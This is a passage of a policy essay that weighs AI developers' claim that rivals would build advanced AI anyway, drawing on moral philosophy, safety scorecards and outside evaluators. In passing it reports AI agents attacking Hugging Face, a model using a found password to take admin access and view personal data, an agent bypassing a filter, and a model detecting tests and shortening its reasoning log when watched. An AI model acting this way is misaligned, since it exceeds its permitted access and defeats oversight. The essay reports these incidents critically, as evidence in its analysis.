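The claim that China would take its place needs more support. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) relays Amodei's estimate that the leading American labs are seldom more than a few months apart, and that Chinese models seldom trail them by more than six to 12 months. Suppose the leading American company is nine months ahead of China and three months ahead of the next American one. If it drops out, the American lead shrinks to six months. The China argument is therefore mainly an argument against a nationwide pause, and a single developer that relies on it would have to explain why the other American companies couldn't stay ahead.

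Even when applied to countries, the argument has critics who share some of its assumptions. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks which capabilities China would lead in, by how much and for how long, and how a slightly better model would lead to military domination. Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei allows, especially if China had to advance the frontier by itself. Lifland favours a pause and negotiations. If those failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume AI research as slowly as possible without losing. He takes the risk of being replaced seriously, but would find out whether it was real before acting on it.

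In an essay about two possible futures for 2028, Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI, that they already have far more computing power, and that their main task is to avoid making it easier for China to catch up. So China's progress depends partly on what Americans sell or fail to protect. The more effectively Americans limit those sales and protect their technology, the weaker the claim that China would soon build the same thing anyway. If Zarkesh is right about distillation, American companies also help China catch up by releasing the models that are supposed to maintain their lead.

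### The race to the top

In Amodei's theory of influence, which he calls the "Race to the Top", a company shows by example that responsible practices are possible, and market forces push the rest of the industry to copy them. He says the term doesn't mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. Rivals can adopt the safety techniques the company publishes, and its published risk analyses help the public oversee all developers.

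His main evidence is that rivals take an interest in a responsible practice after losing recruits over it. He encourages this by asking recruits to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic. He says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. The mechanism is plausible, and outsiders have noticed it too. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host at 80,000 Hours, says AI companies are scared that their staff will come to see them as the bad guys, because they would then struggle to hire and keep talent.

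But Amodei knows more about why people join Anthropic than about what other companies do when they hear those reasons, and a company can take an interest in a practice without adopting it. Mowshowitz also worries that candidates cite the practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead rivals about how much it matters to recruits. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin describes what protesting staff, journalists and advocates can achieve. They can make a company fear for its reputation with recruits without building a frontier model themselves.

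A better example is the commitment to embedded evaluators, outsiders who check a company's safety practices with roughly an employee's access. Anthropic made it alone in September 2026, and OpenAI then matched it. Mowshowitz calls it an excellent commitment, though he reports that neither company has given the full access it promised, partly because both have intellectual property to hide. OpenAI had its own reason to accept inspection, since its agents had attacked Hugging Face two months earlier, but it acted quickly after Anthropic did. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* lists among the arguments in Anthropic's favour that the company has probably improved some of its competitors' practices, and that commercial success is extremely useful for influencing policy.

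None of this shows that the company has to be first. Amodei says in a footnote that the Race to the Top still works for a company that isn't leading, though less powerfully. Mowshowitz argues from this that if a company can lead by example from second or joint first place, racing towards superintelligence as well isn't worth it, because rivals will copy that too. The footnote is also hard to reconcile with the remark on Calvin's list that "you can't do safety from second place". If Amodei is right, influence is a reason to stay near the frontier, but only the extra influence that comes from leading is a reason to try to lead.

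Zarkesh says Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, then planned to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually came to believe that pushing forward was desirable. It withdrew its promise to pause partly because its rivals hadn't made similar promises. Zarkesh credits Anthropic with setting important precedents for safety and transparency, but thinks its distrust of other developers has held back cooperation. In a part of his letter reported in IT之家's *Anthropic 离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈*, he says it is hard to lead by example after alienating the people you wanted to influence.

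Nobody has measured how much influence Anthropic has had. In the example with three companies, Anthropic would have to remove almost a third of the danger from each of its rivals to offset the danger it adds as another developer. Embedded evaluators might achieve that if they had full access and could stop a dangerous project, but making a rival more interested in some practice probably wouldn't.

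### Whether it would excuse them if it were true

If the developers are right that someone less careful would build the same thing, their choice resembles one Bernard Williams described in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), written with J. J. C. Smart. George, a chemist with young children, can't find work. An older colleague can get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. If he refuses, the job will go to someone with no scruples, who will probably pursue the research with more zeal. If only consequences matter, George should obviously accept. Williams objected that each of us has a special responsibility for what we ourselves do. He thought George's opposition to such weapons was part of who he is, and that George can't be expected to set it aside whenever somebody else's plans make that the efficient thing to do.

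Williams didn't think this always decided the matter. In his other case, a traveller called Jim can save 19 captives by shooting one, and if he refuses, a soldier will shoot all 20. Williams thought Jim probably should shoot. Jim can see the captives and knows what will happen to them if he refuses, whereas a developer can only forecast what its rivals will do.

George has a stronger excuse than a developer does, because he would do good in the laboratory by working slowly. A company that has to stay at the frontier must work about as fast as the rivals it is trying to improve on, so most of the good it does must come from being more careful or from influencing others.

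Jonathan Glover's "It makes no difference whether or not I do it" (1975) deals with two excuses that people often treat as one. One is that my contribution is too small to matter. Glover imagined 100 bandits raiding a village where 100 people each have a bowl of 100 beans. A bandit who takes a whole bowl clearly harms someone. If each bandit instead takes one bean from every bowl, no villager can notice any one bandit's theft, but the villagers all go just as hungry. Glover held that each bandit is still responsible for his share. This is awkward for marginal risk analysis, in which a developer defends itself by arguing that its own model adds little risk.

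The other excuse is that someone else would do it anyway. Glover thought this excuse could sometimes be valid, because he cared about consequences, but he insisted on counting side effects, such as the example a refusal sets. If a frontier developer stopped because its work was too dangerous, these side effects might be unusually large, since it would have to explain its decision to its staff, investors and the public.

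In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit considered a case in which two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Each can truthfully say that the man would have died anyway, but it would be absurd to conclude that neither did wrong. Parfit argued that an act that makes nothing worse by itself can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. He identified the people who together cause a harm as the smallest group who could have prevented it by all acting differently.

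AI developers are more like Parfit's gunmen than like George. George's replacement starts work only if George refuses, but OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are all building at once. If their race ended in catastrophe, each could say that the others would have caused it anyway, but on Parfit's view that wouldn't excuse any of them. A developer that has lowered the overall risk has a better defence, but only if the premises about timing, carelessness and influence are true and it reduced the risk by more than it added.

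Critics and defenders argued over many of the same points again in November 2026, after Scott Alexander criticised a position he called SURA, for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", which holds that a safety-minded company must stop even if it expects the others to continue. Alexander's first choice is a pause that everyone joins, governments included. If that fails, he wants the most careful companies to get well ahead, use their lead to work on safety, and release their AI just before careless rivals overtake them. This fallback resembles a strategy that Amodei says is not what he means by the Race to the Top, though CA23 believes it is Anthropic's real strategy.

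In *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Mowshowitz fully rejects the idea that doing an evil thing is fine because someone else would do it, though he allows that one might sometimes have to do it after weighing costs and benefits, without pretending that it isn't evil. He quotes Alexander's estimates that the overall chance of doom is 25 percent and that a really good version of the fallback plan would have at least a 90 percent chance of working. Those figures compare an excellent plan with the future Alexander expects. To justify one company's participation, Alexander would need to compare the future with that company in the race to the future without it, and the difference might be much smaller.

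Vitalik Buterin (2026) objects in *Contra Scott on SURA* that the fallback is in practice the same as an openly nationalist plan to dominate AI, because people in both camps think they are the good guys and so should accelerate. Alexander has compared his position to supporting the lesser of two evils, a comparison Pace (2026) disputes in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*. The analogy fits an engineer choosing between two existing employers better than a founder, who adds another company to the race.

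Nate Soares, a longtime critic of the race to build superintelligence, isn't sure what the right thing to do is in such circumstances. But in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026) he argues that anyone who builds superintelligence because they can do it more safely has an even greater duty to do everything they can to change the circumstances. On that view, if someone else really would build it, a developer could be permitted to build it too, but would also have to work for a rule that applies to all developers.

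### Experiments on the excuse

Armin Falk, Thomas Neuber and Nora Szech tested how people behave when the excuse is available in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (2020). Participants could take money and have a laboratory mouse killed, or refuse the money and save the mouse. Some decided alone about one mouse. Others decided at the same time in groups of eight, and if even one member took the money, all eight mice died. A little under half of those deciding alone took the money, compared with a majority of those in groups. In a further experiment, group members estimated how likely their own choice was to matter, and those who gave lower estimates were more willing to kill.

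Those participants were probably right that refusing would not save the mice. If each of eight people has a 45 percent chance of taking the money, all eight will refuse less than 1 percent of the time. But nearly half of the people deciding alone took the money when a mouse's life depended on them. So most of the people who took it in groups would probably have taken it alone too, even though each could truthfully have said that the mice were almost certain to die anyway.

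The excuse doesn't always have this effect. In *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets* (2023), Björn Bartling and Yagiz Özdemir let participants take a selfish action, and varied whether another participant could take it if they declined. When no social norm classed the action as immoral, people were more likely to take it if another participant could take it instead. When such a norm existed, having a potential replacement made no clear difference.

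Neither experiment matches the developers' situation, because the participants couldn't claim that taking the money would make anyone safer. But if the results apply to developers at all, they suggest that public condemnation could affect them even if it doesn't change what their rivals do. Alexander and his critics were arguing partly about whether the industry has a norm against racing. An engineer who mostly hears that building superintelligence first is the responsible choice is in the situation where the excuse works.

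### How to tell a belief from a pretext

The mouse experiment shows why proving that someone else would build the technology doesn't settle a developer's motive. Even if the claim is true and the developer believes it, it may not have affected what the developer did. To find out, we would need to know what the developer would do if the claim turned out to be false.

Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project because they feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. When it became clear in late 1944 that Germany wouldn't, Joseph Rotblat resigned, but most of his colleagues stayed. Einstein, who had urged the American government to act, later said that he would have done nothing if he had known the Germans would fail. Those who stayed may have been sincere in 1942 and later found new reasons to continue, such as ending the war with Japan. But Rotblat's resignation makes it clear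 that he had worked on the bomb because he feared a German one.

Saunders draws rules from this history for people who think they have to race. They should write down in advance what would make them stop, such as a comfortable lead or a change in a rival that made its victory less bad. They should keep checking how close their rivals are, so that they don't "race their own shadow", and seriously try alternatives such as negotiation. He says he saw no serious attempt at this at OpenAI, apart from one proposal that went nowhere and the Charter's promise to stop competing, which he thought mostly unrealistic. *Labs should be explicit about why they are building AGI* similarly asks companies to state publicly which specific facts about the world would make them strongly consider stopping. One reader replied that the companies might not actually want to avoid building AGI.

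A developer that sincerely regretted having to race should welcome evidence that it needn't, such as news that a rival had become more careful or that China was further behind than it had thought, and it would pay for better information about both. Zarkesh believes that Anthropic instead has an incentive to keep thinking badly of its competitors because, he writes, the more charitably it views them, the harder it becomes to justify its own acceleration on safety grounds. He says that he didn't appreciate the extent of his own motivated reasoning until he left.

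Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, suggests that a company could get better evidence of how its rivals would respond to a pause by trying one, where at present it can only guess. It would stop its frontier training runs, move the people involved to alignment and products, and resume if the pause didn't lead others to pause. Irving adds that this could be easier to carry out than a promise to pause if others do, because keeping that promise requires acting on ambiguous evidence about competitors, which companies tend not to do.

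Late in 2026 OpenAI published figures for how well its underlying models predict text, which frontier labs normally guard closely, without any assurance that its rivals would do the same. This is a small piece of evidence about OpenAI's willingness to cooperate. Zarkesh calls it a true olive branch and complains that Amodei gave it only one sentence in his November essay. That brief mention is weak evidence that Amodei is closed-minded, and Zarkesh acknowledges that OpenAI may expect to benefit from a pacing rule based on those figures. Anthropic could find out whether OpenAI's gesture is sincere by publishing its own figures.

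## What developers do when restraint costs little

OpenAI may have given its rivals something useful when it published its prediction figures. Most of what people ask of developers would give rivals much less. Publishing a whistleblower policy, for example, doesn't help anyone else build a better model. If competition is what stops developers from being careful, we would expect them to routinely take steps that help rivals so little.

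### How the test works

Suppose a measure costs a developer c, counting everything from staff time to lost customers, and earns it r in goodwill from recruits, regulators and the press. The developer thinks the measure improves safety by an amount b, and would pay w for each unit of safety. It adopts the measure if

wb + r > c

If a measure costs $1 million and earns $400,000 of goodwill, a developer that refuses it values the extra safety at no more than $600,000. That is very little for a company worth billions whose leaders fear a catastrophe, unless the company thinks the measure does almost no good. A refusal therefore reveals most about a developer's priorities when the developer has already promised the measure or called it worthwhile. Adoption reveals less, because even a developer that puts no value on safety will adopt a measure if goodwill covers the cost.

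Comparing companies is another way to test whether competition decides what developers do. If it does, developers that fear the same rivals and compete for the same customers and researchers should behave much alike. If they don't, they must differ in what they want, what they believe or how well they are run, or competitive pressure must be stronger for some than for others.

### Policies anyone could publish

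The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compared nine developers on 37 indicators. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected public documents and survey answers up to June 3, 2026. Seven outside experts then graded the companies on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+).

| Developer | Overall score | Published a safety framework | Published a whistleblower policy |
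|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | Yes | Partly |
| Meta | 1.32 | Yes | Partly |
| Z.ai (China) | 0.88 | No | No |
| Alibaba Cloud (China) | 0.87 | No | No |
| xAI (Musk's company) | 0.65 | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek (China) | 0.47 | No | No |
| Mistral (France) | 0.33 | No | No |

A whistleblower policy sets out where staff can report a danger and how the company will protect them if they do. Anthropic and OpenAI published theirs and stayed at the frontier, so competition is a poor excuse for the companies that didn't. Some of these companies may have a policy that they share only with staff, but publishing it would take little effort.

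Even the published policies include little detail about how companies will investigate complaints. The reviewers also found that several companies didn't follow their own policies. Meta did worst, partly because it was enforcing an agreement that barred someone from criticising it. Enforcing such an agreement involves legal costs, so Meta was spending money to be less open.

All five American companies had published safety frameworks. The institute cautions that Chinese companies may make fewer voluntary promises partly because they work under government standards and draft rules. Comparing American companies with each other is therefore fairer than comparing them with Chinese companies.

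The frameworks seldom put a number on the level of danger that would make the company act. This is weaker evidence of a preference for winning than it seems, because a company can write down a number quickly but may have to obey it for years, and Karnofsky complained that nobody knows enough to choose the right one. Saying who can stop a release is much easier and reveals no secrets. Yet the reviewers couldn't tell which body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment without the executives' agreement, and they found that xAI hadn't given anyone clear authority to decide.

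### Promises made to governments

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned these into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two of them independently scored every company. They agreed 76 percent of the time, and the whole team settled the disagreements.

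OpenAI scored 83 percent, Anthropic 80, Google 77 and Meta 67. The average was 53 percent, and Apple came last with 13. Every company had reported what its models could do, which also helps market them. OpenAI had the top score but got no credit for reporting its models' limitations or the uses they were suited to.

Companies scored an average of 17 percent on protecting model weights from theft, and 11 scored zero. Some may have had good security that they sensibly kept private, since Wang and colleagues counted only public evidence and just one of the eight commitments was about public reporting. Half the companies also scored zero on rewarding outsiders who find flaws, and secrecy can't explain those scores because people need to know about a reward to claim it.

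The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, averaged 74 percent, and the other ten companies averaged 41 percent. If competition made companies skip cheap measures, the companies competing hardest should have scored lowest. However, those companies are also rich, and the commitments suited them better than they suited companies that hardly build models.

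At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks with thresholds for intolerable risk by February 2025. Seven of the nine companies in the index signed. Mistral and Z.ai still had no framework 16 months after the deadline. xAI published a draft in time and promised a final version within three months, but took six. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated frameworks in 2025, which suggests that most signatories did better. The index reviewers gave companies without frameworks a little credit for signing such promises, so a company could gain slightly from a promise it hadn't kept.

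### Reports that came late

A safety report, which developers call a system card or model card, describes the tests a developer ran on a model and the results. The testing can be expensive, but writing up the results takes fairly little work. In three cases from 2025, developers released a model without a report.

- Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25 and published its model card on April 16. It explained that the release was experimental, though the public could already use the model. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments, and Google replied that it was keeping them.
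- OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on April 14 without a system card. It said that the model wasn't a frontier model and so wouldn't get a separate one.
- xAI released Grok 4 on July 9 and published its model card on August 20. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, told critics in the meantime that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities.

None of these explanations mentions rivals. OpenAI's is the most reasonable, because the public learns less from a report on a model that doesn't advance the frontier. Google's is weak, since calling a model experimental doesn't make it safer for its users. Hendrycks's answer makes xAI's delay harder to excuse, because the company already had results to publish.

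Competition could still have contributed. A company may choose a launch date in response to a rival, and the staff who would write the report may be busy finishing the model. But Anthropic, under much the same pressure, published a system card of more than 100 pages on the day it released Claude Opus 4 that May. A company as large as Google could surely have found a few more people to write its report on time.

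### Outsiders with an employee's access

Embedded evaluators are a greater burden, because they take up staff time and could carry secrets to a rival. When Amodei and Altman promised evaluators roughly the same access as an employee in September 2026, Amodei also said that they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, two people familiar with the talks said that on October 5 Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publication. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information and wasn't asking to approve whole reports.

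On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had let in a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have office space, company hardware and about the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can demand narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly challenge a redaction.

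Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the chapter on biological and chemical weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, needs permission to publish. Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture to work as an evaluator, and the two already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators had argued against such ties in an open letter.

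Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes the agreements OpenAI signed with four organisations on November 16. Apollo Research will send six people for four months to look for signs that models secretly work against their developers. METR will study one large training run, which is less than it had proposed. Transluce will spend six weeks on the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will mainly help OpenAI's own researchers understand what happens inside the models.

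Mowshowitz is glad that OpenAI is giving evaluators access but says it is "nothing like employee level". The evaluators can't read the company's internal messages. None of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, though Transluce hopes to study in 2027 how test results affect decisions to release a model. Mowshowitz also notes that OpenAI tied the agreements to the White House accord and didn't mention Altman's pledge.

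### What trade secrets can explain

Anthropic's secrecy has already limited one published assessment. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions and say where they depended on redacted evidence.

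The excuse is credible here, because a rival would benefit from knowing how Anthropic speeds up its research. Anthropic could also defend the redactions on safety grounds, since helping rivals go faster would make the race worse. But METR had already seen the evidence, and the redactions limited what it could publish, so a company can keep trade secrets from the public and still show them to its evaluators.

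Some of OpenAI's restrictions are harder to justify this way. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports that Apollo may speak only to employees OpenAI has selected. OpenAI can already redact confidential information from Apollo's reports, so choosing the employees adds limited protection but could keep Apollo away from staff with complaints. Letting an evaluator check whether OpenAI had run the safety tests it promised also need not reveal much that a rival could use. Anthropic, which has secrets too and faces the same competition, gave METR much more access.

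OpenAI may simply trust outsiders less. In early October it fired three safety researchers, two of whom had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), one of them, Mikita Balesni, said OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He denies sharing trade secrets. In a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI said the three had broken clear rules on sensitive information and that it hadn't fired them for raising concerns. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but OpenAI's remaining staff now have a reason to be careful what they say to evaluators, whatever the written terms allow.

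Evaluators also have reason to be careful, because a company can choose not to invite them back. METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack. The investigation took six, and they got a more complete set of transcripts only on their last visit, after pointing out gaps. They stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually received. But according to Reuters, they admitted that fear of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in had influenced some of their decisions about the report.

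### Costs that rivals don't impose

Developers can reply that few of these measures are free. Lawyers can quote a safety report or a whistleblower policy in court. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and the state's attorney general counted 80 incidents that he said showed a "loss of control". If an evaluator found that OpenAI had ignored its own safety rules, the state might use the finding as evidence.

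Legal risk could be very costly, and it may explain some of OpenAI's caution. But that risk comes from courts and regulators, and a company that keeps quiet to avoid lawsuits would probably do so even without competitors. Legal risk therefore supports the competitive-pressure explanation only if rivals can escape the same risk.

The scores also depend on what graders choose to count. The Future of Life Institute counts whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed a statement the institute organised in 2025 against building superintelligence. Krueger, a critic of the race, is one of the seven reviewers. Wang and colleagues gave companies credit for a helpful step even if they also did something that contradicted it. They gave 14 companies full marks for labelling AI-made audio and images, in many cases because the company didn't make any.

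Still, the two groups used different methods on evidence gathered 17 months apart, and both ranked Anthropic and OpenAI ahead of Google, with Meta behind. Both sets of scores reward openness, so both could mistakenly rate a company that discloses more above one that is more careful. Readers who distrust the scores can instead check whether a company has published a particular policy.

Reputation is a bigger problem for the test. Amodei says responsible practices help Anthropic recruit, so Anthropic might adopt many of them even if it cared only about winning. Its willingness to accept bad publicity would be better evidence of its motives. In May, METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that METR thought showed little about the overall risk. Mowshowitz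 says that risk reports from Anthropic and OpenAI, and sometimes Google, often contain information that embarrasses the companies. This is only modest evidence of sincerity, because people also admire companies for being candid.

### How much the differences show

Anthropic scored four times as high as xAI on the index, though they compete for many of the same customers, chips and researchers. Competition alone can't easily explain that gap, or why Meta rose from sixth place to fourth in about half a year while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. xAI may have fallen partly because, for the first time, it didn't answer the survey. But the reviewers noticed that Meta's attitude to the risks of advanced AI had changed after it reshuffled its leaders. If new leaders can change a company's conduct while its rivals stay much the same, the previous leaders probably had some freedom to change it too.

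The differences don't show why some companies were less careful. Musk thinks the risk is high, so xAI's low score probably doesn't come from confidence that AI is safe. He may not care about published policies, or the company may be disorganised. A company that is behind may also face more competitive pressure, and safety reports may win more business for Anthropic than they would for xAI. A high rank also doesn't prove that a company is careful. Anthropic came first with a C+, and no company did better than D+ on preparing for extreme risks from future AI.

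The leading companies' record partly fits the explanation that competitive pressure holds them back. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that reviewers found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped their pledges to pause. The same four companies did best on the less demanding measures. A developer that wanted safety but feared its rivals would behave like this, and so would one that wanted to win and look responsible. To tell them apart, someone would have to find a case where a developer gave up more for safety than it could gain from goodwill.

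## What developers give up when restraint costs a lead

A developer comes closest to losing more than it gains in goodwill when it holds back a finished model, delays a training run, or holds off on using a new model for research, because a rival can use the time to catch up. Anthropic and OpenAI have both held back in at least one of these ways. But even a large sacrifice that a developer makes without its rivals doing the same is evidence about its motives only if a developer bent on winning would have been unlikely to make it.

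### How far a pause should change an observer's mind

Suppose an observer gives even odds that a developer is sincere, meaning that it wants more safety than competition allows, or that it mainly wants to win. She thinks a sincere developer would pause before some risky step with a probability of 0.6, and the other kind with a probability of 0.3. If the developer pauses, the chance that it is sincere is

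(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.30 / 0.45 ≈ 67%

Now suppose that the developer's AI has just broken into another company's computers. Any developer that fears lawsuits and angry customers has a reason to pause, so she raises the probabilities to 0.8 and 0.7. If the developer then pauses, the chance that it is sincere is only 0.40 / 0.75, or about 53 percent.

| | No incident | After an incident |
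|---|---|---|
| Sincere developer pauses | 60% | 80% |
| Other developer pauses | 30% | 70% |
| Chance of sincerity if it pauses | 67% | 53% |
| Chance of sincerity if it goes ahead | 36% | 40% |

The two pauses could be equally long and expensive, but she learns less from the one after the incident because almost any developer would have paused then.

If the developer paused again without an incident, the chance that it is sincere would rise from 67 to 80 percent, provided that an insincere developer's possible reasons for pausing were unrelated each time. If it might have paused both times to impress recruits, the second pause adds much less evidence. Likewise, a long list of good deeds is much weaker evidence of sincerity if they all serve the same commercial purpose.

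These probabilities are made up, and people who argue about real pauses seldom state their own. They mostly disagree about how likely a company that only wanted to win would have been to pause too.

### Models that Anthropic kept back

Anthropic trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in the spring of 2022 but did not release it then, although no incident had forced the company to wait. *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) explained that Anthropic had used the model for safety research instead, and that it generally tried not to speed up progress in AI. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, four months after ChatGPT, saying that the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

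In hindsight, Anthropic gave up the chance to release the first hugely popular chatbot. But a sacrifice is evidence of a developer's motives only to the extent that the developer expected to lose something, and in the spring of 2022 few people expected a chatbot to become that popular. Anthropic was about a year old and may not have had the staff or chips to serve millions of users. The public also has only the company's word for its reasons. In its favour, Anthropic didn't explain the decision until it was ready to release the model, so it earned little public goodwill in the meantime.

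Anthropic delayed another release, for a shorter time, in February 2025. According to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which relays a Bloomberg report, safety staff warned Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then about to launch, might help people make biological weapons. Rivals were rushing out their own models, and Amodei was closing an investment round that valued Anthropic at more than $61 billion. He told staff to take the time they needed, a decision he called painful. After almost a week of tests, they concluded that the model was less capable than they had feared, and Anthropic released it.

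A week's delay is a small loss compared with what a company would lose if it helped someone build a biological weapon. Anthropic's policy at the time also required it to add safeguards, weaken the model or postpone the launch if the model had crossed the danger threshold. An ambitious chief executive might well have waited too, though he might have been tempted to accept a quicker answer.

Anthropic's longest delay in 2026 involved Claude Mythos, which it announced in April and judged too dangerous to offer to the general public. In October, Amodei wrote on X that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Tech Trenches, a software blog whose author is very sceptical of Anthropic, quotes the post and treats those four months as a much bigger concession than the delay the company announced in November.

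If Amodei's account is right, Anthropic's handling of Mythos is the best evidence in its record that it will sacrifice a lead. The company thought the model was ahead of everyone else's, and kept most customers from using it while competitors caught up. But Amodei gave his estimate months later, while defending the company against critics, and nobody can observe what would have happened if Anthropic had released Mythos in February.

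A chip shortage could also have reduced what Anthropic gave up by delaying. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) describes several agreements that Anthropic made between May and October 2026 to buy up to $120.5 billion of computing power from SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company. Anthropic may therefore not have had enough chips in February to serve its most advanced model to everyone who wanted it. This is a guess from the dates, and Anthropic could have responded to a shortage by charging more instead of restricting access. If the guess is right, though, waiting lost Anthropic less revenue than Amodei's description suggests.

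### Pauses after something went wrong

After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, for two weeks. It announced the pause on August 18 and kept its largest planned run on hold until August 28. Rodriguez says OpenAI held that run longer also because it had found its new model, GPT-6 Astra, to be extremely good at hacking, and wanted to tighten security and run more tests. She calls this the kind of expensive decision that AI companies almost never make.

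Anthropic also suspended some of its hacking tests and paused the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning in response to an incident. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that four Anthropic models reached real computer systems during hacking tests, in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours, because someone had left the test environment connected to the internet. One model used a password it had found to become an administrator of another organisation's system, and then looked at an individual's personal data.

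These pauses belong in the right-hand column of the table. A company whose AI is breaking into other people's computers has to find out why, even if it cares only about its lead, because it could face lawsuits and lose customers. The pauses show that both companies can stop some work when they have to, but they are weak evidence of what either would do without an emergency.

OpenAI's pause in September was broader. On September 20, an agent in training bypassed a filter and sent questions to a chatbot outside the company. OpenAI stopped that training run and later said it would pause all other training and testing in which its most capable models used tools. It set no date for resuming the work, which would depend on better safeguards. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites, so OpenAI may have been reacting to more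 than one failure.

A developer that wanted only to limit the damage might have stopped the affected run, fixed the filter and carried on with the rest. By stopping other work as well, OpenAI seems to have gone further than the incident of September 20 required, which makes this pause somewhat more informative than the one in August. But after several failures in three months, a company can't be confident that the next will be confined to a single run.

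OpenAI then gave up a public release planned for October. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists, under September 28, OpenAI's decision to halt GPT-6.1 Astra because of its researchers' safety concerns. In internal tests, the model didn't reliably keep to what it was authorised to do. The Wall Street Journal had reported the decision.

Holding back a nearly finished product is expensive because the developer has already paid to train it and can't yet sell it. But the defect was a commercial problem as well as a danger, because customers don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions. OpenAI may also have lost only one version of the model. By late October, Mowshowitz was already looking ahead to GPT-6.2 in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

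### The release of GPT-6 Astra

Rodriguez says that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.1, even though the researchers who tested it had told the company they couldn't tell whether it was safe. By her account, they found that Astra recognised it was in a test around half the time, so good behaviour in a test was weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. Developers also check models by reading the chain of thought, a written log of the model's reasoning, but Astra wrote much less in its log when the researchers told it that someone was reading it.

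OpenAI began releasing Astra on September 3, less than a week after restarting its largest training run. It started with selected customers and made the public version refuse advanced hacking requests. Those limits reduce the danger from people who would misuse the model, but they do less about the possibility that Astra behaves well only when there are signs that it is being watched. OpenAI nevertheless described it as "the world's most intelligent and aligned model".

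The testers had doubts but hadn't found that Astra was dangerous. A few more weeks might not have resolved those doubts, because nobody had a reliable way to test a model that recognises when it is being tested. Getting an answer could have taken OpenAI a year, and a company that gives up a few weeks of its lead for safety may still refuse to give up a year.

OpenAI could instead have kept Astra with the selected customers until the testers had better methods, or told the public that it didn't know whether the model was safe. Admitting this would have lost OpenAI some sales but very little of its technical lead. The release is therefore evidence that OpenAI wanted to sell Astra more than it wanted to resolve the doubt about its safety, though its leaders may also have believed that a model of that strength couldn't do catastrophic harm.

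In 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its safety framework allowing it to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Rodriguez cites the clause as a sign of competitive pressure. It would be a better defence of the release if OpenAI had named the competitor and the system.

### Six weeks before a training run

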